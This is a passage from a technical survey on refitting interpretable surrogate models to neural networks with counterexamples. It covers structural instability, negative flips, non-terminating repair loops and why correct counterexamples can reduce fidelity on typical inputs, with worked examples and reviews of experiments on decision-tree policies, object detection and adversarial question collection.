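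Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, measured how often surrogate trees change in this way. For each of eight datasets, they trained one random forest, then fitted a six-layer tree to its outputs 100 times, each time on a fresh sample of generated inputs nine times the size of the training set. The 100 fits produced between 93 and 100 different trees on seven of the datasets, and 70 on the eighth. They kept each forest fixed and added no counterexamples, so resampling the inputs was enough to change the tree.

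To fix this, Zhou and colleagues queried the forest for more points at each node until a statistical test showed that a new sample would probably lead to the same split. The noise in the measured gap between two splits shrinks with the square root of the number of points, so detecting a gap half as wide takes four times as many points. They allowed up to 500,000 points per node.

| Dataset | Different trees in 100 fits, fixed sample | Different trees in 100 fits, larger samples as needed | Fits giving the commonest tree, larger samples |
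|---|---|---|---|
| Depression questionnaire | 100 | 6 | 86 |
| Breast cancer | 99 | 6 | 69 |
| Red wine | 100 | 26 | 18 |
| Cars | 70 | 41 | 13 |

Both kinds of tree agreed with the forest about equally often, roughly 80% of the time or more. Typical fidelity therefore doesn't indicate whether a refit will produce an unfamiliar tree. Rayegan, Li and Menzies (2026), in *Is Model Instability just Noise to be Tolerated*, also found that different trees can give similar predictions, in their case trees that recommend settings for software systems. Better settings raised the number of test cases on which 20 repeated runs gave similar predictions from 364 to 1,740 out of 12,700, but the trees remained as varied as before.

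How much a reproducible structure matters depends on what the surrogate is for. Zhou and colleagues point out that if a tree replaces the original model, its path correctly explains its own predictions even if chance influenced its splits. People who read the tree to learn about the original model need a structure that another fit would reproduce.

Refitting a clinical decision tree when new patient data arrive can give doctors a very different tree. In *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models*, Bertsimas and Digalakis (2023) trained a tree on half of a dataset of cancer patients, then refitted it on the whole dataset. The tree's depth fell from four to two, and the number of features it used fell from five to two. They argue that many trees with different structures predict almost equally well, so a little more data can change which one is chosen.

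To address this, they fitted many trees to resampled versions of the enlarged data and preferred those closest in structure to trees fitted to the old data. On the same cancer data, the tree then kept its features, and one threshold moved by about 7% of its range. Over six clinical datasets, the most stable trees were 38% closer to the old ones than the most accurate trees were, but their AUC (the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) was lower, at 0.763 versus 0.80. Part of that gap arises because the comparison is with the most accurate trees. The most stable trees still beat ordinary cross-validated ones on three of the six datasets.

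Suzuki builds the preference into the fit itself. The method, CART-BCTX, describes each prediction by the range of each feature that leads to its leaf, and minimises

average error + λ × average change in these ranges,

taking the second average only over points that the old tree got right. Suzuki fitted old trees to 500 points and new trees to those plus another 500, on ten datasets. With a small λ, the new trees improved about as much as ordinary refits and changed less. As λ rose, the trees changed still less but gained less accuracy. These trees learned from ordinary labelled data, but the same objective would work with a network's outputs as labels, and the analyst could choose the points whose explanations matter most.

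Other kinds of surrogate may be easier to keep stable. Côté and Côté (2026), in *Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing*, studied models that add up a separate curve for each feature and, where needed, for pairs of features. Linear models of this kind were stable when retrained on enlarged data if the numerical features were centred. For more flexible models, the changes that substantially improved stability with a negligible effect on accuracy included keeping the tuning settings fixed instead of reselecting them.

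### A refit can break what an earlier one corrected

The four-leaf tree outputs 1 from 0.0925 to 0.1175. The next search returns x = 0.095, where the network outputs 0. A refit moves the tree's lower threshold to 0.1025, halfway between 0.095 and 0.11. Typical fidelity rises again, from 99% to 99.5%, but the new tree is wrong on inputs from 0.10 up to 0.1025, which the previous tree got right.

Researchers who study model updates call it a negative flip when the new model is wrong on an input that the old model got right. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) measures the negative flip rate as a share of all test inputs, which here is 0.25%. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) divides instead by the number of inputs the old model got right. The denominator matters a great deal for earlier counterexamples. If the old surrogate was right on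 eight of them and a refit breaks four, those four are 0.4% of a test set of 1,000 inputs but half of the corrections the analyst had made.

Negative flips are common when people retrain on old and new data together. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports a high rate for text classifiers retrained from the same starting weights on the combined data. According to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), slight shifts in an image classifier's decision boundary can reverse even confident, correct predictions.

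A global refit can undo earlier corrections even though the counterexamples remain in the training data. An ordinary refit minimises total error, and when the model lacks the capacity to fit every point, getting a few isolated points wrong adds the least error. Common settings can have the same effect. Suzuki required every leaf to hold at least 1% of the training points. With 500 points the minimum is five, so seven neighbouring counterexamples can have a leaf of their own. With 1,000 points the minimum is ten, so the next refit has to group them with other nearby points, and the leaf may take the label of those points instead.

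It is also hard to predict which answers a refit will flip. The 2026 work on language models found no signal that universally predicts regressions. With a surrogate, the analyst can check for them after refitting by running the new surrogate on all the counterexamples. This takes no further queries to the network, since the counterexamples already have its labels. The check is similar to testing cornerstone cases in ripple-down rules, except that a failure here calls for another refit, which may cause other errors.

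### The loop need not end

In *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter ask when a loop of search and repair is certain to stop. They study neural networks and some simpler models, not surrogates. The model must satisfy a specification, such as keeping an output above zero for every input in a given range. Each time the verifier finds a violation, the optimiser picks the best parameters that satisfy the specification at every counterexample so far.

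They prove that the loop stops for linear regression models with linear specifications if the verifier always returns the worst violation. Over a box of inputs, a linear model's worst violation is always at a corner. A box has finitely many corners, and once the optimiser has to satisfy the specification at a corner, the model cannot violate it there again. For neural networks, the loop can run forever if the inputs are unbounded. They leave open whether it always stops when the inputs are bounded.

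If the verifier may return any violation instead of the worst one, the loop can run forever even with a single parameter. For example, take a model that outputs θ − x for x between 0 and 1. The specification requires the output never to be negative, and the optimiser keeps θ as close to zero as it can, so the only solution is θ = 1. Suppose θ starts at 0 and the verifier returns x = 1/2 − 1/(N + 2) in round N, which gives 1/6, 1/4, 3/10 and so on. Each repair sets θ to the latest x, so θ approaches 1/2 and never reaches 1. A verifier that looked for the worst violation would return x = 1 in the first round, and the loop would finish after one repair.

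This hardly mattered in the experiments. Taking the first violation found usually led to a successful repair. On the larger networks it was also usually faster overall, although it tended to need more rounds.

With surrogates, the loop can also continue for two other reasons. An ordinary refit may leave some earlier counterexamples wrong, so the same input can come back repeatedly, whereas the optimiser in this analysis must satisfy all of them. A surrogate small enough to read may also be unable to match the network everywhere, as with the one-threshold surrogate. The four-leaf tree could match the network exactly, but it places its thresholds halfway between labelled points. Further counterexamples move those thresholds closer to 0.10 and 0.12 but will rarely put them exactly there.

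The analyst therefore needs a stopping rule that tolerates some disagreement. For example, if a surrogate agrees with the network on all of 300 fresh typical inputs, its disagreement rate on such inputs is below 1% with 95% confidence, because a surrogate with a higher rate would pass this test less than 5% of the time.

DAgger avoids the question by running for a set number of rounds and keeping the best imitator. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, do the same with image classifiers that rely on irrelevant cues, such as a copyright tag in the corner of a photograph. Their method alters images until the classifier changes its answer. If a teacher judges that the relevant feature has not changed, the method adds the altered image to the training data with its true label and retrains the classifier.

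Ordinary validation accuracy is a poor way to choose among the rounds, because the validation images may contain the same misleading cues as the training images. Bender and colleagues instead use the share of altered validation images in which, according to the teacher, the relevant feature changed. Typical fidelity has a similar weakness for choosing among refitted surrogates, because rare disagreements barely affect it. Choosing by agreement on counterexamples alone would be no safer, because a surrogate can score well on them while doing worse on typical inputs.

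## Why correct counterexamples can lower agreement on typical inputs

The original network labels every counterexample, so a refit never learns from a wrong label. It can still leave the surrogate agreeing with the network less often on typical inputs. The usual argument for this has three premises:

1. Counterexamples come from a different distribution than typical inputs.
2. The refit minimises a weighted average of the loss on typical inputs and the loss on counterexamples.
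3. No surrogate of the permitted capacity can fit both.

When all three conditions hold, the refit may correct counterexamples by giving up agreement on typical inputs. The argument also gives a limit on how much that agreement can fall.

### The weighted average that a refit minimises

Counterexamples differ from typical inputs because the search keeps only the inputs on which the surrogate and the network disagree. In the interval example, all the counterexamples lie between 0.10 and 0.12, where only 2% of typical inputs fall. Random sampling from the typical distribution produces the same mismatch unless the analyst also keeps the inputs on which the two models agree, as DAgger does.

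Burger makes the general point that the distribution used to measure a surrogate's agreement need not be the one used to fit it. Typical fidelity is measured on the distribution of typical inputs, so adding counterexamples changes the distribution used for fitting but not the one used for measurement.

Let L_typ(s) be the average loss of a surrogate s on the typical points in the training data, and L_cex(s) its average loss on the counterexamples. With 0-1 loss, each disagreement counts as 1 and each agreement as 0, so L_typ is the share of typical training points on which surrogate and network disagree. The refit minimises

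(1 − α) × L_typ(s) + α × L_cex(s),

where α is the counterexample share. If n typical points and m counterexamples all count equally, α is m/(n + m). Work on transfer learning, which combines data from two sources, uses the same formula. *On the Generalization for Transfer Learning*, a 2022 analysis, treats α as a parameter to choose, and an analyst refitting a surrogate could likewise set it by reweighting the points.

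### A limit on the damage

Call the old surrogate s₀ and the refitted one s₁. The fitting algorithm could have returned s₀ again, so if it finds the true minimum, the weighted average for s₁ is no higher than for s₀. Rearranging that inequality gives

L_typ(s₁) − L_typ(s₀) ≤ α/(1 − α) × (L_cex(s₀) − L_cex(s₁)).

With 0-1 loss, the last bracket is at most 1, so disagreement on typical points rises by at most α/(1 − α). When all points count equally, this is m/n, the ratio of counterexamples to typical points. Adding 10 counterexamples to 1,000 typical points therefore lowers agreement on the typical points by at most one percentage point. The net number of typical points the refit breaks also cannot exceed the net number of counterexamples it corrects.

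The limit grows as counterexamples accumulate. If the analyst adds 20 each round and never adds typical inputs, the limit relative to the first surrogate is 2 percentage points after one round and 40 after twenty.

Greedy tree algorithms often miss the true minimum, but the bound still holds as long as s₁ does at least as well as s₀ on the enlarged dataset. An analyst can check this by running both surrogates on that dataset, and can keep s₀ if it does better. The bound applies only to the typical points in the training data. If there are few of them, fidelity on new typical inputs can fall by more than the bound.

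The same ratio appears in the theory of learning from corrupted data. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) describes a setting in which an adversary controls each training point with probability η and can give it any input and label. If the learner must give a fixed answer for each input, the best error it can guarantee is about η/(1 − η), which it can achieve by minimising training error. The damage in that setting comes from false labels, since the learner's family of models contains the true function, whereas counterexamples have true labels and cause damage because the surrogate's capacity is limited.

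Blanc also proves that a learner can halve the error by answering some inputs at random. Random mixtures of members of the original family are not enough to do this, but models that combine majority votes among up to seven members are. A surrogate built from such votes would no longer be the simple model the analyst wanted to read.

### The tipping point in the interval example

With n typical points in the interval example, the threshold at 0.5 gets 0.02n wrong, along with all m counterexamples. A threshold at 0.10 gets every counterexample right but 0.38n typical points wrong, namely those between 0.12 and 0.5. No other position does better than both of these, so the refit moves the threshold when

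0.02n + m > 0.38n, or m > 0.36n.

At that point counterexamples make up 0.36/1.36, or about 26%, of the data. With 1,000 typical points, the refits go as follows.

| Counterexamples added | Errors at threshold 0.5 | Errors at threshold 0.10 | Threshold after refit | Typical fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 380 | 0.5 | 98% |
| 100 | 120 | 380 | 0.5 | 98% |
| 350 | 370 | 380 | 0.5 | 98% |
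| 370 | 390 | 380 | 0.10 | 62% |
| 1,000 | 1,020 | 380 | 0.10 | 62% |

The fall of 36 points equals the ratio m/n at the tipping point, so no tighter bound can hold for every case. Past the tipping point the bound is loose. With 1,000 counterexamples it allows a fall of 100 points, but the actual fall is still 36.

An analyst adding counterexamples a few at a time would get no warning before the surrogate changes. Adding up to 350 leaves it unchanged and still wrong on every counterexample. With 370, the refit corrects 390 training points and makes 380 others wrong, a net gain of ten. Agreement on the counterexamples rises from 0% to 100%, so anyone who checks only those would count the refit as a success.

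Jumps of this kind also occur in much larger models. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, trained language models on web text mixed with invented biographies, then tested how many of the biographical facts the models could recall. A model with 70 million parameters recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 10% to 25% of the training data, and recall began to improve steadily only above 30%. Longer training barely helped. At 20%, the model had trained on each biography about 3,000 times and still recalled almost none of the facts.

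Gu and colleagues explain this as a problem of allocating limited capacity. The model that minimises total loss uses its capacity where it reduces the loss most, so it learns the biographies only once they are common enough in the training mixture. Larger models started to learn them at smaller shares of the mixture. This supports the idea that a small change in the mixture can switch what a model fits. However, the biographies were new facts rather than corrections, and the recall figures do not show how much performance on web text suffered.

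Extra capacity removes the conflict in the interval example. A surrogate with thresholds at 0.10, 0.12 and 0.5 matches the network everywhere, so both losses are zero and the same surrogate is best for any α.

### A line fitted to a network that levels off

When outputs are numbers, a single counterexample can greatly reduce a surrogate's agreement with the network on typical inputs. Suppose the network outputs x when x is between −1 and 1, outputs 1 for anything larger and −1 for anything smaller. The surrogate is a line through the origin, bx, with its slope b fitted by least squares. Typical inputs are uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. A fit to 100 typical points gives a slope of exactly 1, so the surrogate matches the network on every typical input.

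The search then returns x = 10, where the network outputs 1 and the surrogate outputs 10. The least-squares slope is an average of each point's ratio of output to input, weighted by x². The 100 typical points have a ratio of 1 and a total weight of about 33.3, because x² averages one third over the range. The counterexample has a ratio of 0.1 and a weight of 100. The new slope is

(33.3 × 1 + 100 × 0.1) / 133.3 ≈ 0.33.

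| Counterexamples at x = 10 | Slope | Surrogate's output at 10 | Typical inputs with outputs within 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10 | 100% |
| One | 0.33 | 3.3 | 15% |
| Ten | 0.13 | 1.3 | 11% |

After one counterexample, the surrogate loses most of its fidelity on typical inputs, and its output at 10 is still more than three times too large. Even ten counterexamples do not bring that output down to 1.

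Under 0-1 loss, one counterexample among 100 typical points would lower agreement on those points by at most one percentage point. Squared loss has no such limit, because the loss at one point can be far greater than 1. At x = 10, the refit reduced the squared disagreement from 81 to about 5, which outweighs a small loss on each of the 100 typical points. The effect depends strongly on distance, and one counterexample at x = 2 would lower the slope only to 0.95.

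Minimising absolute instead of squared disagreement would make the fit less sensitive to a single distant point, but would bring back the tipping point. The slope would stay at 1 with up to four counterexamples at x = 10 and drop to 0.1 with six.

A local patch does not lower agreement on typical inputs in this way. An exception that outputs 1 above x = 1 and −1 below x = −1 corrects the surrogate everywhere, and no typical input falls in its patch region.

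Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014) explain in *Models as Approximations, Part I* that the best-fitting line in linear regression depends on where the inputs fall if and only if the true relationship is not linear. They also note that a line may look correct over a narrow range of inputs and fail over a wider one. The clipped network is an extreme case because the line fits it exactly over the whole typical range and becomes a poor model only when a counterexample extends that range.

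### When the surrogate has enough capacity

Similar results hold for more flexible models. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, studied kernel ridge regression, a method that can fit many kinds of curve. As the data grow, an unweighted fit approaches the best approximation for the training distribution, which may differ from the best one for the distribution where people use the model. If the model can represent the true function exactly, that function is the best approximation for both distributions, and the fit approaches it. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves that, for a large class of problems where the model can represent the truth, no method improves on the ordinary unweighted fit by more than a constant factor.

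These results suggest that counterexamples are harmless to a surrogate with enough capacity, provided there is also enough data. Refitting on few points can lower fidelity on typical inputs even when the surrogate could match the network exactly.

If the network's interval runs only from 0.109 to 0.111, it holds 0.2% of inputs, so the four-leaf tree fitted to 20 evenly spaced typical points starts with 99.8% typical fidelity. The search again returns x = 0.11, and the refitted tree again outputs 1 from 0.0925 to 0.1175. The tree is now correct inside the network's interval but wrong on the rest of this wider range, which holds 2.3% of inputs. Typical fidelity falls to 97.7%, although the tree gets all 21 training points right and has enough leaves to match the network everywhere.

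The tree had too little data to show how far the correction should extend.

### How a correct label can mislead a linear model

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, analysed this effect mathematically to explain why adversarial training often lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Adversarial training adds slightly altered inputs, chosen to fool the model, and gives them the labels of the originals. Nakkiran had earlier proposed that the models lacked the capacity to be both accurate and robust. Raghunathan and colleagues doubted this, because deep networks can fit even random labels. They also found that the loss of accuracy shrank as the training set grew, which suggests that the cause is a shortage of data.

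The analysis uses linear regression with exact labels, and the true function belongs to the family of models. Because there are more coefficients than data points, many sets of coefficients fit the data perfectly. The algorithm picks the set with the smallest sum of squared coefficients.

Their three-feature example carries over to surrogates. Suppose the network's output equals the first feature, so its coefficients are 1, 0 and 0. The features are uncorrelated with mean zero, and the average square is 1 for the first feature and 10 for the second. The only typical point in the data is (0, 0, 1), where the network outputs 0. The smallest coefficients that fit this point are all zero, so the surrogate always outputs 0, and its average squared disagreement with the network on typical inputs is 1.

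The search now returns (1, 1, 0), where the network outputs 1 and the surrogate outputs 0. The refit needs the first two coefficients to add up to 1, and the smallest way to do that is 0.5 each. This brings the first coefficient closer to its true value but moves the second away from 0, where it had been right. Errors in the second coefficient matter ten times as much on typical inputs. The average squared disagreement becomes

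1 × 0.5² + 10 × 0.5² = 2.75.

The refit corrected the counterexample but nearly tripled the disagreement on typical inputs, even though the label was correct and the family of models contains the network.

In the general case, Raghunathan and colleagues split the old surrogate's error into a part v that the new data correct and a part w that remains. Let Σ be the matrix of average products of the features. The fall in typical error is then

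vᵀΣv + 2wᵀΣv.

The first term is never negative, but the second is negative when the two parts partly cancelled each other on typical inputs before the refit, which removes only one of them. In the example, v is (0.5, 0.5, 0) and w is (0.5, −0.5, 0). The first term is 2.75 and the second is −4.5. Their sum is −1.75, so typical error rises by 1.75, from 1 to 2.75.

They also list conditions under which added points never do harm. This holds if all features are uncorrelated and vary equally, or if the data together determine every coefficient. A single added point is also safe if it is an eigenvector of Σ. When features are uncorrelated, any point with only one non-zero feature is an eigenvector. For instance, a counterexample at (1, 0, 0) would have set the first coefficient to 1 and left the second at 0.

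Many surrogates easily meet the second condition. A linear surrogate with 20 features needs only 20 linearly independent labelled inputs. The danger is greater when a surrogate has thousands of features, such as one per vocabulary word, or when a tree has so many leaves that each contains only a few points.

### Adding typical inputs labelled by a model

The remedy that Raghunathan and colleagues studied is robust self-training, which other researchers had proposed as a way to make models more robust. It has two steps:

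1. Train a model on the ordinary labelled data, and use it to label a large number of unlabelled typical inputs.
2. Train a second model on all of these inputs, requiring it to be robust to altered versions of them.

The extra inputs keep the second model's predictions close to the first model's on typical inputs. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that, for linear regression with exact labels and unlimited unlabelled inputs, the second model's ordinary error is never higher than the first's.

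The same idea works in the three-feature example. The first two coefficients must still add up to 1 to fit the counterexample, but the correction now uses the pair that changes the old predictions least on typical inputs, instead of the smallest pair.

| Data and fitting rule | First two coefficients | Typical squared disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Typical point only | 0, 0 | 1 |
| With the counterexample, smallest coefficients | 0.5, 0.5 | 2.75 |
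| With the counterexample, closest to old predictions | 0.91, 0.09 | 0.09 |

The first surrogate always output 0, so its predictions were poor. Staying close to them on typical inputs still helps, because it discourages changes to the second coefficient.

In self-training, the first model may mislabel some of the extra inputs, but when a surrogate is refitted, the original network can label them all correctly. If the surrogate lacks the capacity to fit both typical inputs and counterexamples, though, adding typical inputs only lowers the counterexamples' share of the training data. This protects agreement on typical inputs by making the refit less likely to correct the counterexamples.

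Raghunathan and colleagues also tested robust self-training on neural image classifiers, using the CIFAR-10 dataset of small photographs and 500,000 extra unlabelled images.

| Training method | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy on attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Standard self-training, with extra images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Adversarial with robust self-training | 91.8% | 58.5% |

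Robust self-training recovered more than half of the accuracy lost to adversarial training, whereas in the linear theory it recovers all of it. The fairest comparison is with ordinary self-training, which used the same extra images and reached 96.4%. When the training targeted rotated and shifted images, adversarial training did not reduce ordinary accuracy, and robust self-training raised it slightly, from 95.0% to 95.8%.

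### Later work on the cost of extra data

Later research supports the idea that correct examples can do harm when data is scarce, but also identifies other causes. *Generalization error of min-norm interpolators in transfer learning* (Song, Gu and colleagues, 2024) analyses a single linear model, again with more coefficients than data points, that must fit two datasets exactly. With noisy labels, adding the second dataset can increase the error even if the same true function generated both. Labels from a deterministic network have no such noise. Without noise, and with uncorrelated features that vary equally, the paper's formula implies that adding data from the same function always helps, which agrees with the first safe condition of Raghunathan and colleagues.

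Song and colleagues also found that data from a different distribution can be more useful than data from the typical one. In one family of examples, this happened when there were fewer than half as many added points as features. With more added points, the difference in distribution increased the error. So adding unusual inputs is not always worse than adding typical ones, at least for linear models with very little data.

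Adversarial training can lower accuracy on typical inputs however much data there is. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves this for a simplified form of the transformer, the architecture behind most language models. The drop comes from the objective rather than from a shortage of data or capacity. The model minimises the adversarial loss as well as any model could, but the classifier that does this is not the one most accurate on typical inputs. The result does not carry over directly to surrogates, because the labels are assigned differently. Adversarial training gives an altered input the label of the original, even if the alteration has moved it into another class, whereas the analyst gets a new label from the network.

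In practice, adversarially trained models have commonly been less accurate on ordinary inputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained image classifiers with ordinarily trained ones. Where an ordinarily trained model of the same or a similar architecture was available, the average loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs ranged from 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points across four benchmarks. Only two adversarially trained classifiers did better than their counterparts, both by less than half a point. The comparison does not separate the possible causes, and some of the paired models differed in architecture.

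### Telling a lack of capacity from a lack of data

Experiments on distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher network, are closer to surrogate fitting. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) reports that students often disagree with their teachers even when they have the capacity to match them perfectly. It suggests that the data may not determine the teacher's function well enough, or that training may fail to find a student that matches the teacher even on the training data. When the experimenters added generated images to the training set, students agreed with their teachers more often.

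The training points can help an analyst tell these causes apart. If the refit gets many typical training points wrong that the old surrogate got right, either the surrogate lacks capacity or the algorithm has missed a better fit. The single threshold at 0.10, for example, got 380 of 1,000 typical points wrong. The analyst could then find out which cause is responsible by allowing more leaves or thresholds, or by using a more exact fitting algorithm.

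If the refit gets every training point right and fidelity on fresh typical inputs still falls, the data are too sparse. The four-leaf tree with the narrow interval is an example. The network outputs 0 at both 0.10 and 0.12, and adding those two points would narrow the strip to between 0.105 and 0.115 and raise typical fidelity from 97.7% to 99.2%. Querying the network even closer to 0.11 would raise it above the 99.8% that the tree had before the counterexample.

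## What happened to typical performance when counterexamples were added

The worked examples show that adding correctly labelled counterexamples can lower fidelity on typical inputs, but they do not show how often this happens with trained models. In most experiments that tested both counterexamples and typical inputs, performance on typical inputs improved or barely changed. The clearest loss occurred in small decision trees, the models most like surrogates.

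These experiments tested control policies, an object detector and language models. None refitted a surrogate to a network's labels, so typical performance here means reward or accuracy on ordinary inputs, not agreement with an original network.

### Decision trees fine-tuned where a proof failed

König and colleagues, whose verifier rejected trees with near-perfect average returns, also used its output to improve such trees. They worked on two standard control problems. In CartPole, the policy balances a pole, and in MountainCar, it drives a car back and forth in a valley until the car is fast enough to climb out.

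Their method, VESPA, starts with a tree of depth seven that has already learned the task by reinforcement learning. On CartPole, each round has four steps:

1. A verifier works out which states the tree can reach from the permitted starting states, one time step at a time, until some of them might be unsafe.
2. It traces those states back ten steps, to regions from which the tree may go on to fail.
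3. Reinforcement learning fine-tunes the tree for 100,000 steps, starting half of the episodes in these regions and half in ordinary starting states.
4. The new tree replaces the old one if the verifier can prove it safe for at least as many steps.

A control version runs the same loop but starts every episode in an ordinary state, so any systematic difference between the two comes from the counterexamples. In CartPole, the return is the number of steps before the policy fails, up to 500.

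| | Before | With counterexamples | Without counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, verified safe steps | 63.8 | at least 92.7 | at least 85.2 |
| CartPole, mean return | 496 | 423 | 477 |
| MountainCar, runs with a full safety proof | 0 of 60 | 53 of 60 | 46 of 60 |
| MountainCar, mean return | 84 | 92 | 92 |

On CartPole, the trees became safer in fewer rounds with counterexamples, reaching about as many verified steps after two rounds as they did after ten without them. But the final trees lost 73 points of return, compared with 19 in the control. The median return was still 492 with counterexamples and 500 without, so most of the loss came from a minority of badly damaged trees.

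König and colleagues suggest episode length as a likely reason. Fine-tuning episodes end at step 200, while the return covers up to 500 steps. A tree could therefore learn to survive for 200 steps in a way that fails later, for example by letting the cart drift slowly towards the end of the track.

Both versions used the 200-step limit, so the limit alone doesn't explain why the counterexamples made the loss larger. It might explain it indirectly, because an episode that starts in a counterexample region runs only for the remaining steps. An episode that starts at step 55, for example, lasts at most 145 steps. Fine-tuning with 500-step episodes would test this, but König and colleagues do not report such a run.

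Part of the gap may also come from when the runs stopped. The verifier ran out of memory and ended 40 of the 48 runs with counterexamples and 26 of the 48 without. After four rounds, the return was 439 with counterexamples and 462 without, a gap of only 23 points. The control then recovered to 477, but most of the runs with counterexamples had already ended and could not recover. The rule for accepting a new tree did not prevent the loss either, because it did not depend on the return.

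MountainCar differs from CartPole in two ways that could explain why typical performance did not fall there. First, the verifier traced failures back over all 200 steps, so every counterexample region lay within the ordinary starting states. The counterexamples were typical inputs given extra weight, whereas on CartPole they were states from the middle of an episode, shortly before a possible failure. Second, a MountainCar episode ends when the car reaches the goal, so if it does so within 200 steps, a longer time limit would not reveal a later failure. The results are consistent with both explanations and do not distinguish between them.

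The trees are small and readable, like surrogates, and the loop resembles the search and repair of a surrogate. However, no network supplies a correct action for each state. A counterexample only determines where an episode starts, and the method learns from reward. The method also adjusts an existing tree instead of fitting a new one.

König and colleagues verified 21 actual surrogates, trees that VIPER had extracted from a neural policy, but did not fine-tune them. One tree had a near-maximal return and broke the safety constraint from only 12 of 100 million sampled starts. A test of 1,000 episodes would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of catching a failure that rare. Repairing such a tree could not noticeably raise its typical performance, but could lower it.

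### An object detector retrained over three cycles

In a much earlier experiment, adding counterexamples caused almost no loss of performance on ordinary inputs. In *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) retrained squeezeDet, a neural network that detects cars in images for autonomous driving. A generator made their images by pasting one to three cars onto a road scene and varying the positions, brightness, contrast and other settings. Because the generator placed the cars, it could label each image automatically.

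The researchers began with 1,500 training images and 750 test images. In each cycle they generated random images until they had enough counterexamples, which were images on which the detector's precision or recall was below 0.75. (Precision is the share of detected cars that are real, and recall is the share of real cars that are detected.) They added half of the counterexamples to the training data and kept the other half as a new test set. They tried four ratios of counterexamples to original training images, from 0.08 to 0.50, and built the next cycle on the best of the four detectors.

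The precision of some of these detectors was as follows.

| Detector | Original test set | First counterexample set | Second set | Third set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.985 | 0.696 | – | – |
| First cycle, ratio 0.17 (best) | 0.988 | 0.820 | 0.592 | – |
| Second cycle, ratio 0.50 (best) | 0.990 | 0.865 | 0.822 | 0.531 |
| Third cycle, ratio 0.17 | 0.997 | 0.838 | 0.810 | 0.879 |
| Third cycle, ratio 0.50 | 0.991 | 0.751 | 0.789 | 0.790 |

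Across all twelve retrained detectors, precision on the original test set stayed between 0.983 and 0.997, and recall was always slightly higher than before.

Scores on earlier counterexamples were less stable. All four detectors from the third cycle had lower precision on the first and second counterexample sets than the detector they were built on. At a ratio of 0.50, precision on the first set fell from 0.865 to 0.751, two thirds of the way back to the original detector's 0.696. Keeping the earlier counterexamples in the training data therefore did not preserve the correction on similar images. Precision on the original test set rose slightly, so testing on that set alone would have missed the decline.

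This setup resembles surrogate fitting more than its subject suggests, because the labels are exact and take no effort to obtain, and the loop keeps all the old data and searches for new failures after each fit. The main difference is that a neural detector can represent far more than a readable surrogate. The counterexamples also came from the same generator as the ordinary images, so fitting them may have required little change to what the detector already did well.

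It is less clear that the counterexamples caused the small gains on the original test set. Each retrained detector had more training images, and Dreossi and colleagues did not compare it with a detector given the same number of additional ordinary images.

### Questions that fooled a model, and questions that did not

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) made that comparison in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. Their models read a short passage and mark the words that answer a question about it. The researchers randomly assigned paid workers to write questions either with no model involved or while trying to fool a model. Workers in the second group earned a bonus each time they succeeded. All the workers saw passages from the same pool and wrote five questions for each.

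The experiment with BERT, a widely used language model, used three training sets of about 11,300 questions each, with the same number of questions per passage. The first contained only questions that had fooled BERT. The second contained questions chosen at random from all those the same workers wrote, whether or not they had fooled BERT. The third contained standard questions from workers who had no model to fool.

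The table shows the percentage of answers that BERT got exactly right after training on its original 23,100 questions, either alone or with one of these sets.

| Training data | Original validation questions | New standard questions | New questions that fooled BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 73.3 | 32.5 | 0.0 |
| Original + fooling questions | 72.2 | 52.6 | 39.9 |
| Original + random questions from the same workers | 72.5 | 62.6 | 38.1 |
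| Original + standard questions | 72.1 | 69.0 | 33.4 |

Accuracy on the original questions fell by about one point whichever set was added, so the loss cannot be attributed to the fooling questions. Keeping the original training data mattered much more. BERT's accuracy on the original questions was 34.5% when it trained on the fooling questions alone, 48.6% with the standard questions alone, and 66.1% with an equally small sample of the original questions.

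Training on fooling questions improved performance on new standard questions a good deal, but training on standard questions improved it far more. The two middle rows show how much of this difference comes from selection, because the same group of workers wrote both sets, but one keeps only the questions that fooled the model. That selection raised performance by less than two points on fooling questions and lowered it by ten on standard ones. Unlike DAgger, a counterexample loop makes the same selection.

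Accuracy sometimes fell on questions from other sources. Kaushik and colleagues tested the models on 12 other question-answering datasets. For RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT, adding the fooling questions lowered the exact-match score on ten of the 12, while adding standard questions lowered it on four. On SearchQA, the score fell from 39.7% to 28.2% with fooling questions and to 36.0% with standard ones. One of the two exceptions was DROP, which was also built with questions that models got wrong. The fooling questions raised its score from 37.2% to 43.3%, more than the standard questions did.

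A likely reason is that people ask about different things when they are trying to fool a model. Among 1,130 held-out questions of each kind, 50 of the questions written to fool the model began with "when", compared with 148 of the standard ones. BERT may have been good at dates, so workers who wanted the bonus had reason to avoid them. This is the mismatch between counterexamples and typical inputs that the theory assumes.

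The experiment is good evidence about the effect of selection but weaker evidence about surrogates, because BERT has ample capacity and people wrote both the questions and the answers. A surrogate's labels come from the network it approximates, which gives the correct label for any input.

### Why twenty rounds gave a different result

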